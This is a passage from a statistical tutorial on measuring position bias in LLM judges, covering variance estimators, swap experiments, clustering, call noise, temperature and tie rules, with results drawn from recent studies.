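where $s_1^2$ and $s_0^2$ are the observed variances in the two groups. Since $S_\tau^2$ can't be negative, $\hat V$ is too large on average unless every pair has the same effect. Statisticians call such an estimator *conservative*. It can still come out too small in a particular audit, because $s_1^2$ and $s_0^2$ are themselves estimates.

Imai extends the result to experiments that match similar units in pairs and flip a coin to decide which of the two gets the treatment. In a position audit, the two answers are the matched units and first place is the treatment. Each pair contributes a difference of +1 if the first answer wins and −1 if it loses, and Imai's variance estimator for $\hat\tau$ becomes

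$$\frac{4\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n-1}.$$

This is the binomial formula on the scale of $\tau$, with $n-1$ in place of $n$. The binomial formula is therefore valid without assuming that all pairs are alike, though it is conservative for the pairs tested.

With binary verdicts, the auditor can tighten the bound on the variance a little. If $\tau = 0.2$, order must affect the verdict in at least 20% of pairs, so at most 80% are unaffected, and the variance of the first-place rate is at most $0.8 \times 0.25/n = 0.20/n$. Ding and Dasgupta (2015), in *A Potential Tale of Two by Two Tables from Completely Randomized Experiments*, prove the corresponding bound for a fixed split and subtract $|\hat\tau|(1-|\hat\tau|)/(n-1)$ from Neyman's estimate. If A wins 15 of 20 pairs when first and 5 of 20 when second, the correction reduces the estimated variance by 32%, from 0.020 to 0.013. They warn that the corrected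 estimate can be too small in small samples. For scores, *Sharp bounds on the variance in randomized experiments* (2014) gives the narrowest range of variances compatible with the data.

A fixed split can also be much more precise than coin flips if one system usually wins. Suppose A is the new model, and the judge prefers it in every pair where order makes no difference. Suppose also that A wins 90% of pairs when shown first and 70% when shown second. With 200 pairs, the true standard error of the first-place rate is 0.027 under coin flips. Showing A first in exactly 100 pairs lowers it to 0.017, because the rate no longer depends on how often the coin put the better model first. An auditor who has already flipped the coins can get most of this gain by comparing A's two win rates instead of counting first-place wins.

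### From the tested pairs to new ones

If the 200 pairs are a random sample from a very large collection, the extra 0.09 in the binomial formula is correct, because another sample would contain a different mix of order-sensitive pairs. That variation adds $0.09/n$ to the variance, for a total of exactly $0.24/n$. Imai proves the general version, in which the standard variance estimator is biased upwards for the tested pairs but unbiased for the population they came from.

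In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) takes the second view by default, treating the questions in a benchmark as draws from an unseen, infinite "super-population". This assumption makes sense if people care about the skill behind the score, but an auditor who only wants to know whether position distorted one leaderboard doesn't need it.

The judge and the wording of its prompt may also change, as well as the pairs. Messing (2026) argues in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that the usual error bars ignore these choices. In Messing's applications to safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. With data from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard built on users' votes, the usual 95% intervals covered the true value less often as the sample grew.

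Suppose the first-place rate varies between equally reasonable judge prompts with a standard deviation of 0.03, and the auditor uses one of them. With 200 pairs, the usual 95% interval covers the average rate over all such prompts about 86% of the time. With 5,000 pairs, it covers that average only about 34% of the time, because the interval is narrower but the prompts vary as much as before. Adding pairs makes the estimate for that one prompt more precise, but a better estimate of the average over prompts requires testing more prompts.

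### One order or both?

Suppose the auditor is limited to 200 calls. The auditor could show 200 pairs once each, or pick 100 of those pairs at random and show each in both orders.

With both orders and no call noise, the auditor sees $p_i$ exactly for each chosen pair. It is 1, 0 or 1/2, with variance 0.09 across pairs, so the remaining uncertainty comes only from the 100 pairs left out. For a random half of 200 pairs, the variance of the average is about

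$$\frac{0.09}{100}\left(1 - \frac{100}{200}\right) = 0.00045.$$

| Design | Standard error for these 200 pairs | Standard error for a large population |
|---|---|---|
| 200 pairs, one order each | 0.027 | 0.035 |
| 100 pairs, both orders | 0.021 | 0.030 |

In this example, showing each pair in both orders gives a more precise estimate than showing it in only one, even though the auditor sees half as many pairs. With 400 calls, an auditor can show all 200 pairs both ways, which leaves no error for those pairs and a standard error of 0.021 for the population.

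More generally, let $c$ be the share of pairs in which order makes no difference. In a sample from a large population, $m$ calls in one order each give a variance of $p(1-p)/m$. The variance of $p_i$ across pairs is $p(1-p) - c/4$, so spending the same $m$ calls on $m/2$ pairs in both orders gives

$$\frac{p(1-p) - c/4}{m/2} = \frac{2p(1-p) - c/2}{m}.$$

This is smaller than $p(1-p)/m$ when

$$p(1-p) < \frac{c}{2}.$$

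In the example, 0.24 is less than 0.30. The condition is the same, apart from a negligible correction, when the auditor cares only about the original 200 pairs. Equivalently, the share of order-sensitive pairs, $1-c$, must be below $(1+\tau^2)/2$. So if fewer than half of the pairs are sensitive to order, showing both orders always gives the smaller error.

Most judges probably meet this condition. In the test by Mikhailov and colleagues, nearly two thirds of verdicts stayed the same after the swap, although that figure includes ties and call noise. A judge that always picks the first slot in 30% of pairs and the second in another 30% would not meet it, since $p(1-p) = 0.25$ and $c/2 = 0.20$. For that judge, 200 different pairs would tell the auditor more about the average.

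The comparison also assumes that a new pair costs nothing beyond the call. If someone has to write or generate the answers, the case for running each pair in both orders is even stronger. The comparison also assumes that the auditor sets the order by independent coin flips and counts first-place wins. If one model wins nearly all the pairs where order makes no difference, a single-order audit with a fixed split can be more precise than running both orders, as in the case above with a standard error of 0.017. An auditor can't estimate $c$ from single-order data, so it might make sense to run a few dozen pairs in both orders first.

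### When one coin flip covers several pairs

So far each pair has had its own coin flip. Suppose instead that the 200 pairs come from 20 prompts, with ten pairs each, and one coin flip per prompt decides whether the new model's answer comes first in all ten. Within each prompt, the judge always picks the first slot in three pairs, the second in one, and the new model's answer in the other six. The first answer therefore wins nine of the ten pairs when the new model's answer comes first and three when it comes second.

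The first-place rate for a prompt is therefore 0.9 or 0.3, with variance 0.09. Over 20 prompts, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.09/20} = 0.067$, about twice what the binomial formula gives for 200 pairs. If the judge preferred the new model in three of those six pairs and the old model in the other three, the first answer would win six out of ten either way, and the coin flip would add no error. The auditor can handle both cases by calculating the first-place rate for each prompt and estimating the error from the spread of those 20 rates. This is called *clustering* the standard errors, and it also applies when one flip sets the order for a rater's whole session.

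In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue that the decision to cluster depends on the design. Clustering is necessary if the experimenter assigned treatments by group, or if the groups are a sample from a larger population of groups. If neither is true, they say, the analyst shouldn't cluster, even if doing so would change the standard errors. Analysts often cluster because results within a group resemble each other, which Abadie and colleagues consider the wrong reason.

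In one simulation of a population with 100 groups, the treatment has an effect of +1 in half the groups and −1 in the other half. Individuals are sampled and assigned to treatment independently. Ordinary standard errors are accurate, while those clustered by group are much too large. A judge could produce similar data by favouring the first slot in coding tasks and the second in writing tasks. If the order of each pair was randomized independently and the auditor cares only about these tasks, clustering by task needlessly widens the interval. If the tasks are a sample from a larger set, the auditor should cluster by task.

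This second reason can matter a great deal. Miller calculated standard errors with and without clustering by passage for the scores of Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Clustering tripled the standard error. On RACE-H, another reading test with 3,498 questions about 1,045 passages, clustering increased the standard error by only 10%.

Data files often give each comparison two rows, one for each answer, with columns for whether the answer came first and whether it won. This can cause a subtler error, because the two rows share one coin flip, and if one answer wins the other must lose. In *At What Level Should One Cluster Standard Errors*, de Chaisemartin and Ramirez-Cuellar (2019) studied regressions that include a separate intercept for each pair but cluster by the individual unit. When the treatment effect is constant, the estimated variance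 is on average half the true variance. In the 30/10/60 example, the regression would give about $0.12/n$ for the first-place rate instead of the true $0.15/n$. The shortfall is less than half because the usual conservatism partly offsets it. Clustering by pair restores the $0.24/n$.

When an evaluation uses a more complicated draw, it may not be obvious what to estimate. *Neymanian inference in randomized experiments* (2024) points out that Neyman's estimator has no unique or natural extension to general designs. An auditor planning such a draw should probably choose the variance estimator before collecting any verdicts.

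### What call noise changes

For a noisy judge, the probability $p_i$ of picking the answer shown first in pair $i$, averaged over the two orders, can take any value from 0 to 1. If the judge in the example becomes less reliable, the answer shown first might win 90% of the time in pairs where it used to always win, and 10% of the time in pairs where it used to always lose. The first-place rate would then fall to 0.58. With independent coin flips and judge calls, the true variance would rise from $0.15/n$ to $0.186/n$, while the binomial formula would still give about $0.24/n$. The formula remains conservative because a single verdict per pair already includes the noise.

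An auditor who can call the judge twice on the same pair should make one call in each order. Suppose the judge prefers A with probability 0.8 in either order. Two calls in the same randomly chosen order give a first-place rate with variance 0.17, while one call in each order gives 0.08. Both designs average out the judge's noise equally well, but using both orders also removes the variance that comes from choosing the order at random. Its variance is never higher, whatever the judge's probabilities.

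Repeating calls on the same question has diminishing returns. Miller gives the example of a benchmark with right-or-wrong answers, where the model's chance of success on a question is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Asking each question twice reduces the variance of the average score by a third, and asking four times reduces it by half. Repeats cannot reduce it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from which questions are in the test.

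In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared models on many benchmarks and found that the noise from generating different answers was typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions. On the mathematics test MATH500, the standard error due to questions was usually less than half the standard error due to repeated answers. The models were taking tests, not comparing answers as judges do, so position audits may give different results.

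Setting the judge's *temperature*, which controls how randomly the model chooses its words, to zero removes call noise but can also change the position effect that the auditor set out to measure. Miller advises against it unless the auditor wants to study the judge at that setting. For example, if a judge picks the first answer with probability 0.55 in every pair, whatever the answers are, its average position effect is 0.1. At temperature zero, it would always give its most likely verdict, which is the first answer, and the effect would be 1. If the judge answers with a single letter and the provider reveals the probability of each letter, Miller recommends using those probabilities directly. This doesn't work for a judge that reasons at length before its verdict.

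### When Fisher and Neyman disagree

Fisher's sharp null, that order changes no verdict, implies Neyman's weak null, that the average effect of order is zero. Evidence against the weak null is therefore also evidence against the sharp null. Yet *A Paradox From Randomization-Based Causal Inference* (Ding, 2014) shows that the standard tests often reject the weak null but not the sharp null.

Suppose the first answer wins 32 of 50 pairs. Fisher's test uses the binomial distribution with probability 1/2 and gives a two-sided p-value of 0.065. Neyman's approach divides the win rate's excess over one half, 0.14, by its estimated standard error, 0.068, and gives a p-value of about 0.04. At the 5% level, the auditor would reject Neyman's hypothesis that the average position effect is zero but not Fisher's hypothesis that there are no position effects.

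The tests measure the luck of the draw differently. Fisher's test assumes that order has no effect, so every pair contributes a variance of 1/4. Neyman's estimate uses the observed rate and gives $\hat p(1-\hat p)$, which is smaller whenever $\hat p$ isn't 1/2. On the scale of $\tau$, Ding finds that the two variances differ by about $\tau^2/n$. For the 30/10/60 judge and 200 pairs, the standard errors of the first-place rate are:

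| Method | Variance × $n$ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| True value for the tested pairs | 0.15 | 0.027 |
| Bound using $\lvert\tau\rvert$ | 0.20 | 0.032 |
| Neyman | 0.24 | 0.035 |
| Fisher, assuming no effect | 0.25 | 0.035 |

The difference between the last two is tiny here, and it grows with the size of the effect. In practice, much of the disagreement can come from comparing an exact calculation with an approximate one. Ding gives a real example with 86 matched pairs, of which 24 had different outcomes for the two members, split 16 to 8. The one-sided p-values are 0.049 for Neyman and 0.076 for Fisher. With a normal approximation, Fisher's p-value is 0.051, which removes nearly all of the gap.

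Fisher's and Neyman's tests can disagree much more when the groups are unequal and the outcomes are scores instead of binary verdicts. Ding simulated 100 units, with 70 assigned to treatment and outcomes that varied more under treatment. In 1,000 random assignments, Neyman's test rejected its null 70 times and Fisher's rejected its null 8 times, although both nulls were false. If the smaller group has the more variable scores, Fisher's test instead rejects too often as a test of zero average effect, and studentizing the statistic corrects this. Studentizing doesn't help with a simple count of first-place wins, because the studentized statistic ranks the possible results in the same order as the count.

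Some of this may be unfair to Fisher. Bailey (2017), replying to Ding in *Inference from Randomized (Factorial) Experiments*, believes that Fisher usually assumed a constant treatment effect rather than no effect. An analysis that first subtracts a constant effect wouldn't count that effect as noise. This helps little with binary verdicts, where a constant effect is rarely plausible.

The paradox is awkward but not a contradiction, because failing to reject the sharp null is not evidence that it is true. The advantage of Neyman's method relies on large samples, so Ding doesn't conclude that it is better in general. An auditor with 20 pairs should trust the exact test more, but with several hundred, Neyman's interval is usually more useful because it shows how large the average position effect could plausibly be.

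## Experiments that show LLM judges each pair in both orders

In most experiments on position effects in AI judges, the experimenter shows the judge every pair in both orders, rather than randomizing the order, and counts how often the verdict changes. This swap experiment became standard after 2023, when Zheng and colleagues published MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions for comparing chatbots. Researchers still use those questions, and they still treat a reversed verdict as a tie, a remedy from the same period.

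### Four outcomes and an exact test

Leaving ties aside, the judge picks A twice, B twice, the first-shown answer twice or the second-shown answer twice. Let $F$ and $S$ be the numbers of pairs with the last two outcomes, out of $n$ pairs. They give two different summaries:

$$\text{swap inconsistency} = \frac{F+S}{n}, \qquad \hat\tau = \frac{F-S}{n}.$$

*Swap inconsistency* counts every reversal, while the average position effect counts only the surplus in one direction.

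The exact test compares $F$ with $S$. Suppose order doesn't matter and the judge picks A with probability $q$ on each call. It picks the first-shown answer twice if it chooses A when A comes first and B when B comes first, which has probability $q(1-q)$. It picks the second-shown answer twice with the same probability. So each reversed pair is equally likely to count towards $F$ or $S$, even if $q$ differs between pairs. $F$ therefore follows a binomial distribution with $F+S$ trials and probability 1/2. This is the exact form of McNemar's test. With $F = 15$ and $S = 5$, the two-sided p-value is 0.041, the same as we found earlier for 15 wins in 20. The number of pairs the judge decided consistently doesn't affect it.

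Because the experimenter runs both orders by design, the probability of 1/2 comes from noise in the calls rather than a coin flip, so the two calls must be independent and the judge must not change between them. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) warns that a fixed schedule of calls leaves drift over time as a possible explanation, and that separate calls at temperature zero don't rule out drift. If all the A-first calls run in the morning and the provider updates the model at noon, a shift toward choosing system B will look like a preference for the first slot.

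An auditor can restore randomization without extra calls by flipping a coin for each pair to decide which order to run first. Under the sharp null, each of the two calls would have returned the same verdict whichever order it was given. If the two verdicts differ, the coin alone determines whether the pair counts towards $F$ or $S$. The test is then a randomization test, and it stays valid even if the judge drifts.

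If a judge has no call noise, a single reversal disproves the sharp null. A p-value is then useful only for inference about a larger population from which the pairs were randomly sampled.

### What the experiments found

The broadest early study, *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025), tested 15 judges from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families on 22 tasks from MT-Bench and DevBench, a software-development benchmark. Each judge compared answers from many models with a fixed baseline answer, in both orders. The paper reports over 150,000 verdicts in its abstract but over 100,000 in its main text.

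Shi and colleagues report three measures. *Repetition stability* is how often a judge gives its most common verdict when asked exactly the same thing three times. *Position consistency* is the share of pairs in which the same answer wins in both orders. *Preference fairness* runs from −1 for a judge that always picks the first slot to +1 for one that always picks the second. Its formula weights each count of reversals by its share of all reversals and then rescales the difference. Without ties, the weighted difference is

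$$S\cdot\frac{S}{F+S} - F\cdot\frac{F}{F+S} = S - F,$$

so after rescaling, preference fairness is just the average position effect with its sign reversed.

This makes it possible to estimate how often each slot won twice. On DevBench, Claude 3 Haiku had a consistency of 0.23 and a fairness score of 0.75, so it picked the second slot twice in about 76% of pairs and the first slot twice in about 1%. GPT-4 had scores of 0.83 and −0.13 on the same benchmark, so it picked the first slot twice in about 15% of pairs and the second slot twice in about 2%. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 was just as consistent but had almost no preference for either slot.

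Shi and colleagues also found that judges were more consistent when one model was clearly better than the baseline. This is partly because they measured the quality gap by how far a model's win rate was from 50%, counting each reversed pair as half a win. If a judge reverses 40% of a model's pairs, that model's win rate must be between 20% and 80%, so the gap can't exceed 30 points. If the judge reverses only 10%, the gap can reach 45 points.

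*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) is better evidence because it compares the judges with human scores for the texts. Six small judges mostly reversed their verdicts on close pairs. Feng, Wang and colleagues likewise report about 200% more inconsistency when the answers were closer in quality. In their harder set, all six answers to a question came from the same model.

More capable judges still change their verdicts when the order is swapped. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) had eight of them compare two versions of each chatbot answer that placed essentially the same advertisement in different positions. The judges answered six questions about each pair, including which version read more naturally and which advertisement they would be more likely to click. On average, 31.40% of verdicts were inconsistent after the swap, ranging from about 24% for Grok 4.1 to 44% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

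Inconsistency depended at least as much on the question as on the judge. When the advertisements carried a "sponsored" label, GPT-5.4 was inconsistent on 13% of the naturalness questions but 52% of the click questions. Most judges leaned towards the second slot overall, Llama-4-Maverick leaned towards the first, and GPT-5.4 had almost no net preference for either.

In *BayesJudge*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) found a much stronger preference for the second slot. They ran three judges at temperature zero on pairs of news summaries from a dataset of 1,000 pairs, and asked for a single letter, either A or B for the better summary or C for a tie.

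| Judge | Changed verdicts | First slot twice | Second slot twice | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash picked the first slot in both orders for 38 pairs and the second slot in both orders for 68. The exact test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.005, which may overstate the evidence because the 1,000 pairs come from only 100 news articles and reversals could cluster by article. Zhang and colleagues call the judge effectively position-invariant because the interval for its bias in their statistical model includes zero, but that seems premature given the imbalance.

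Claude Haiku 4.5 looked far less biased in a larger comparison. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 judges on MT-Bench pairs in both orders, also at temperature zero. They measured how far the first slot's win rate was from 50%, ignoring the direction. The results ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. For five judges, we can compare this with the other two experiments, using the counts above and each judge's overall preference about advertisements:

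| Judge | MT-Bench, distance from 50% | Other task, distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.1 points | about 40, towards second (summaries) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.7 | about 12, towards second (summaries) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8 | 13 to 15, towards second (advertisements) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.4 | 8 to 9, towards second (advertisements) |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.3 | about 1, towards second (advertisements) |

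GPT-5.4 has the largest bias of the five judges on MT-Bench and a negligible one on advertisements. The experiments used different prompts as well as different material, so it's unclear which caused the difference. But a position effect measured on one benchmark is a poor guide to the same judge's behaviour elsewhere. Norman and colleagues recommend reporting the distance from 50%, which is useful, but without the sign readers can't tell whether two judges' biases would cancel or add up. The direction also varies between judges. The 12 judges that Mikhailov and colleagues tested leaned towards the first slot on average.

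Reversal rates are often higher on harder material. Across 16 judges, Norman and colleagues found a median reversal rate of 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 13% to 38%. But the rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on JudgeBench were 0.58 times those on MT-Bench.

The problem persists in newer models. *mimeo* (2026) used Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Terra Pro and Grok 4.6 as judges, and each judge's verdicts in the two orders agreed on 54% to 93% of pairs, depending on the judge, the experiment and the question. Claude Opus 5 alone ranged from 54% to 88%. But in *AgentLens* (2026), which compares coding agents side by side, swapping the agents left the direction of all five metrics unchanged, both for a close pair and for a clearly unequal one. Those metrics are averages, so individual reversals can cancel out.

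Ties complicate all these comparisons because, as *mimeo* points out, 50% isn't the chance rate of agreement for a judge that can call a tie. If a judge ignores the answers and picks the first slot, the second slot or a tie with probabilities $f$, $s$ and $t$, its two verdicts agree with probability $2fs + t^2$, so a judge that always calls a tie is perfectly consistent. When the advertisements in the advertising experiment had no label, Gemini 3.1 Pro was inconsistent on only 12% of the questions about which version was more helpful. It called a tie on 91% of those questions, so random verdicts with the same share of ties would have been inconsistent only about 17% of the time.

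### How much of the inconsistency is noise

Swap inconsistency also includes call noise. Let $a$ be the probability that the judge picks A when A comes first and $b$ the probability that it picks A when B comes first. The probability of a reversal is

$$a(1-b) + (1-a)b = (a-b)^2 + a(1-a) + b(1-b).$$

The first term on the right is the square of the position effect, and the other two are noise. If a judge picks A 80% of the time in either order, it reverses its choice 32% of the time even though there is no position effect. If it picks A 90% of the time when A is first and 70% when A is second, it reverses 34% of the time, and the position effect accounts for only 4 of the 34 percentage points.

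The noise terms also equal the rate at which two calls in the *same* order disagree, averaged over the two orders. An auditor can therefore estimate the squared position effect by making two calls in each order and subtracting the disagreement rate within orders from the disagreement rate between orders.

Data from Shi and colleagues allow a rough version of this calculation. GPT-4's repetition stability on MT-Bench was 0.97. If three identical calls give their most common verdict 97% of the time, any two of them disagree about 6% of the time. GPT-4 reversed 18% of its verdicts after the swap, about 12 percentage points more than repetition alone would produce. So about two thirds of the reversals probably reflect position, although the repeated calls covered only a small sample of the pairs.

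Even without repeated calls, we can sometimes rule out noise as the whole explanation for a judge's inconsistency. Feng, Wang and colleagues tested three small judges on 1,120 pairs and found inconsistency rates of 76.2% for Llama3-8B-Instruct, 25.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and 44.4% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The judges could call ties, so each call had three possible verdicts. If order doesn't matter, two independent calls disagree most often when all three verdicts are equally likely, and even then they disagree only two thirds of the time. Llama's rate is well above that limit, so position must be responsible for some of its inconsistency. Noise alone could, in principle, explain the other two rates.

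For Qwen3-4B, other evidence from the same study makes this unlikely. Feng, Wang and colleagues ran the judge ten times on 650 questions with 15 pairs each, and its average inconsistency had a variance of about $2.2\times10^{-6}$ across runs. If every pair had an independent 44% chance of reversing in each run, the variance would be about $2.5\times10^{-5}$, roughly ten times as large. Mostly the same pairs seem to have reversed each time. A pair that reverses almost every time must have a strong position effect, because noise alone can't make a pair reverse that often.

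Repeating calls in only one order cannot reveal position bias, because a judge that always picks the first answer gives the same result every time. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B had the largest position bias of any judge, yet its test-retest reliability of 0.992 was among the highest.

### Separating wording, order and noise

The wording of the prompt can change a verdict too, and a position effect may exist under one wording but not another. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) separates these effects with a *crossed design*, which combines every prompt with both orders and repeats each combination several times. The main experiment used 40 pairs, 48 rewordings of the prompt, two orders and four calls per combination, for a total of 15,360 calls per model at each temperature.

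For one pair, let $P_{ko}$ be the list of probabilities of each verdict under prompt $k$ and order $o$. The possible verdicts are the two candidates, a tie and an invalid answer. Let $P_k$ be the average over orders, $P_o$ the average over the $K$ prompts and $\bar P$ the overall average. The four components are

$$U_{\text{prompt}} = \frac1K\sum_k \lVert P_k-\bar P\rVert^2, \qquad U_{\text{order}} = \frac12\sum_o \lVert P_o-\bar P\rVert^2,$$

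$$U_{\text{int}} = \frac{1}{2K}\sum_{k,o}\lVert P_{ko}-P_k-P_o+\bar P\rVert^2, \qquad U_{\text{call}} = \frac{1}{2K}\sum_{k,o}\left(1-\lVert P_{ko}\rVert^2\right).$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. $U_{\text{prompt}}$ measures how much verdicts depend on the wording, and $U_{\text{order}}$ measures how much they depend on position. The interaction, $U_{\text{int}}$, measures how much the position effect varies between prompts. $U_{\text{call}}$ is the probability that two calls with the same prompt and order disagree. The four terms add up to the probability that two calls disagree when each has its own randomly chosen prompt and order.

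If the only verdicts are A and B, and order has the same effect under every prompt, then $U_{\text{order}} = (a-b)^2/2$. More generally, the inconsistency in an ordinary swap experiment that keeps the prompt fixed is

$$U_{\text{call}} + 2U_{\text{order}} + 2U_{\text{int}}.$$

The auditor doesn't know the probabilities and sees only a few calls for each combination. Two prompts with identical probabilities will usually produce different counts, so a calculation that treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities will find a prompt effect where there is none. With $R$ calls per combination, it overstates the prompt component by

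$$\frac{K-1}{2KR}\,U_{\text{call}}$$

on average. The error arises because $\lVert P_{ko}\rVert^2$ is the probability that two independent calls agree, and squaring the observed frequencies also counts each call's agreement with itself, which is certain. Feng, Meng and colleagues instead calculate the share of *distinct* calls that agree, which is an unbiased estimate.

One test of the correction gave Qwen the same prompt under different hidden labels, so the true prompt effect was zero. With two calls per combination, the uncorrected estimate was 0.0406 and the corrected one was −0.0053. An unbiased estimate of a zero effect will sometimes be negative. In another comparison, Qwen3.6 appeared more sensitive to wording than Gemma-3 before the correction and less sensitive after it. Call noise made up 76% of Qwen's total disagreement in that comparison. Order was the largest component for Gemma-3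 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which fits Haiku's extreme results on news summaries.

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the noise, as one would expect, but increased the other components in the table:

| Component | Qwen3.6-27B, temperature 1 | Qwen3.6-27B, temperature 0 | Gemma4-31B, change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call noise | 0.354 | 0.006 | −0.045 |
| Prompt | 0.011 | 0.054 | +0.014 |
| Order | 0.055 | 0.178 | about +0.005 |

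Qwen's prompt component rose nearly fivefold (interval 3.3 to 8.5 times, reflecting the randomness of the calls). The uncorrected estimate was 0.0546 at both temperatures because a fall in noise almost exactly offset this increase. The prompt result also held for both models on 320 new pairs and with 24 new prompts.

To see why cooling can have this effect, suppose half the prompts make the judge lean slightly towards A and the other half slightly towards B. At temperature 1, most of the disagreement is random. At temperature 0, the judge always gives the verdict it leans towards on each prompt, so all the disagreement comes from the wording. As we saw earlier, cooling can also make a judge that leans slightly towards the first slot choose it every time.

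In an ordinary swap experiment with Qwen at temperature 1, call noise would add 35 percentage points to the inconsistency and the order component would add 11. At temperature 0, call noise would add 0.6 points and the order component would add 36.

### Calling a reversal a tie

The usual remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), for example, records every inconsistent pair as a tie. This removes the advantage of being shown first, because a judge that chooses by position alone produces only ties.

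Counting a tie as half a win makes the rule the same as averaging the two verdicts, since one win and one loss also average to a half. The average treats both systems equally, but a strong position effect still shrinks the measured difference between them. Suppose the quality term in the logistic formula from the first section is 1, so that A would win 73% of the time without a position effect, and the preference for the first slot is 2. A then wins 95% of the time when first and 27% when second. The average is 61%, so A's lead over an even split falls from 23 percentage points to 11.

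The rule can also leave few verdicts. In the same example, the judge reverses 71% of the time. When it doesn't, it picks the better answer 88% of the time, so the remaining verdicts are more reliable. In *WARP* (2026), which evaluates generated answers with five judges, Claude Sonnet 4 had a tie rate of 46%. When the judges did prefer one answer, they agreed on which one 85% to 100% of the time. Those figures probably overstate how often the judges would agree across all pairs, because the rule tends to remove the closest and hardest ones. *WARP* also interprets a higher tie rate as a sign of stronger position bias, but the rate includes call noise and pairs that the judge considers equal.

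How much the lost verdicts matter depends on what the judge is used for. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, the small model Gemma-3-4B was almost entirely indecisive on close pairs, yet its verdicts on the other pairs were enough to produce a ranking about as good as those of much more consistent judges. The same model would be of little use to someone who needs to pick the better of two similar answers.

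Feng, Meng and colleagues tested the effect of the tie rule itself. They collected votes in groups of four, using two prompts in both orders. Under their strict rule, the judge abstains if no candidate has more votes than every other verdict. Under an alternative rule, a fair coin settles a 2–2 split between the candidates and everything else stays the same. A coin gets half of these splits right on average, so

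$$\text{accuracy with coin} = \text{strict accuracy} + \tfrac12 \times \text{share of 2–2 splits}.$$

Lowering Qwen's temperature from 1 to 0 raised the share of 2–2 splits from 19.06% to 38.75%. With the same votes, accuracy fell by 1.88 percentage points under the strict rule but rose by 7.97 points under the coin rule. The choice of tie rule therefore changed the estimated effect of temperature by 9.84 points, with a 95% interval of 1.68 to 18.01. Neither accuracy change was statistically distinguishable from zero in this experiment. In a later analysis that pooled 240 pairs, the gain under the coin rule was 2.88 points, with an interval of 1.02 to 4.73. For Gemma, whose share of splits barely changed, the choice of rule changed the estimate by only 0.47 points.

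Position seems to cause most of Qwen's splits. At temperature zero, all four votes went to the first-shown answer in 905 of 929 splits. A judge with this bias can still favour the correct answer on average. With four votes, two in each order, a judge that picks the correct answer 60% of the time regardless of order gives it a strict majority 47.5% of the time. A judge that picks the correct answer every time in one order and 20% of the time in the other also averages 60%, but it gives the correct answer a strict majority only 36% of the time, because its votes split evenly in the other 64% of cases. If a coin flip decides the splits, the second judge's accuracy is 68%, slightly higher than the first judge's 65%.

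Changing the prompt can have a similar effect. When Feng, Meng and colleagues gave Qwen examples instead of paraphrased instructions, its order component rose from 0.098 to 0.167 and its share of 2–2 splits rose from 28% to 37%. Strict accuracy was 6.36 points lower with the examples, but deciding the splits by coin flip reduced the gap to 1.88 points, and the interval for that gap included zero.

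Whether abstaining is acceptable depends on its cost. If a wrong choice costs 1 and an abstention costs $c$, the estimated change in Qwen's loss from lowering the temperature, under the strict rule, is

$$-0.128 + 0.147\,c.$$

Cooling reduces the loss unless $c$, the penalty for an abstention as a fraction of the penalty for a wrong choice, is above about 0.87, although the evidence is statistically firm only for $c$ below 0.165. If evaluators publish the number of reversals in each direction along with the final scores, readers can apply the tie rule that suits their own penalties.

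## Experiments on lists, answer options and rubric scales

A judge can see a pair of answers in both orders, but longer lists have too many orders to show them all. A list of $k$ answers has $k!$ orders, which is 24 for four answers and 3,628,800 for ten. Much of the evidence on longer lists comes from multiple-choice tests, where a model picks one of several options, similar to how a judge picks the best of several answers.

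### Choosing which orders to run

The simplest approach is to draw a few orders at random for each question. The auditor then knows the probability of every order, but one option may come first in three of four draws by chance.

Cyclic shifts avoid this by repeatedly moving the first item to the end. For four items, the orders are 1-2-3-4, 2-3-4-1, 3-4-1-2 and 4-1-2-3. This is a simple *Latin square*, a grid in which each item appears once in every row and every column, so each item appears in each position equally often. But item 2 comes directly after item 1 in three of the four orders. If item 1 is a terrible answer that makes the next one look good, item 2 benefits three times and items 3 and 4 never do. A Williams square fixes this by also varying which items are next to each other.

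Using the list only forwards and backwards takes fewer runs, but it keeps items 1 and 4 at the ends and items 2 and 3 in the middle. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Park and Lee, 2026) shows that combining an order with its reversal cancels a steady preference for earlier or later places but not a preference for the ends.

Even cyclic shifts add many questions to a test. *SciHorizon-GENE* (2026), a test of knowledge about genes, moves the correct option through every position, which turns 2,710 questions into 9,010. Cyclic shifts also miss some order effects. When Ok and colleagues ran all 24 orders, the model's chosen option changed at least once on 47% of questions, compared with 38% under the four cyclic shifts. The two methods ranked the models almost identically, so cyclic shifts are fine for comparing models, but they don't prove that the answer to a particular question is stable.

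### Why accurate models can look unbiased

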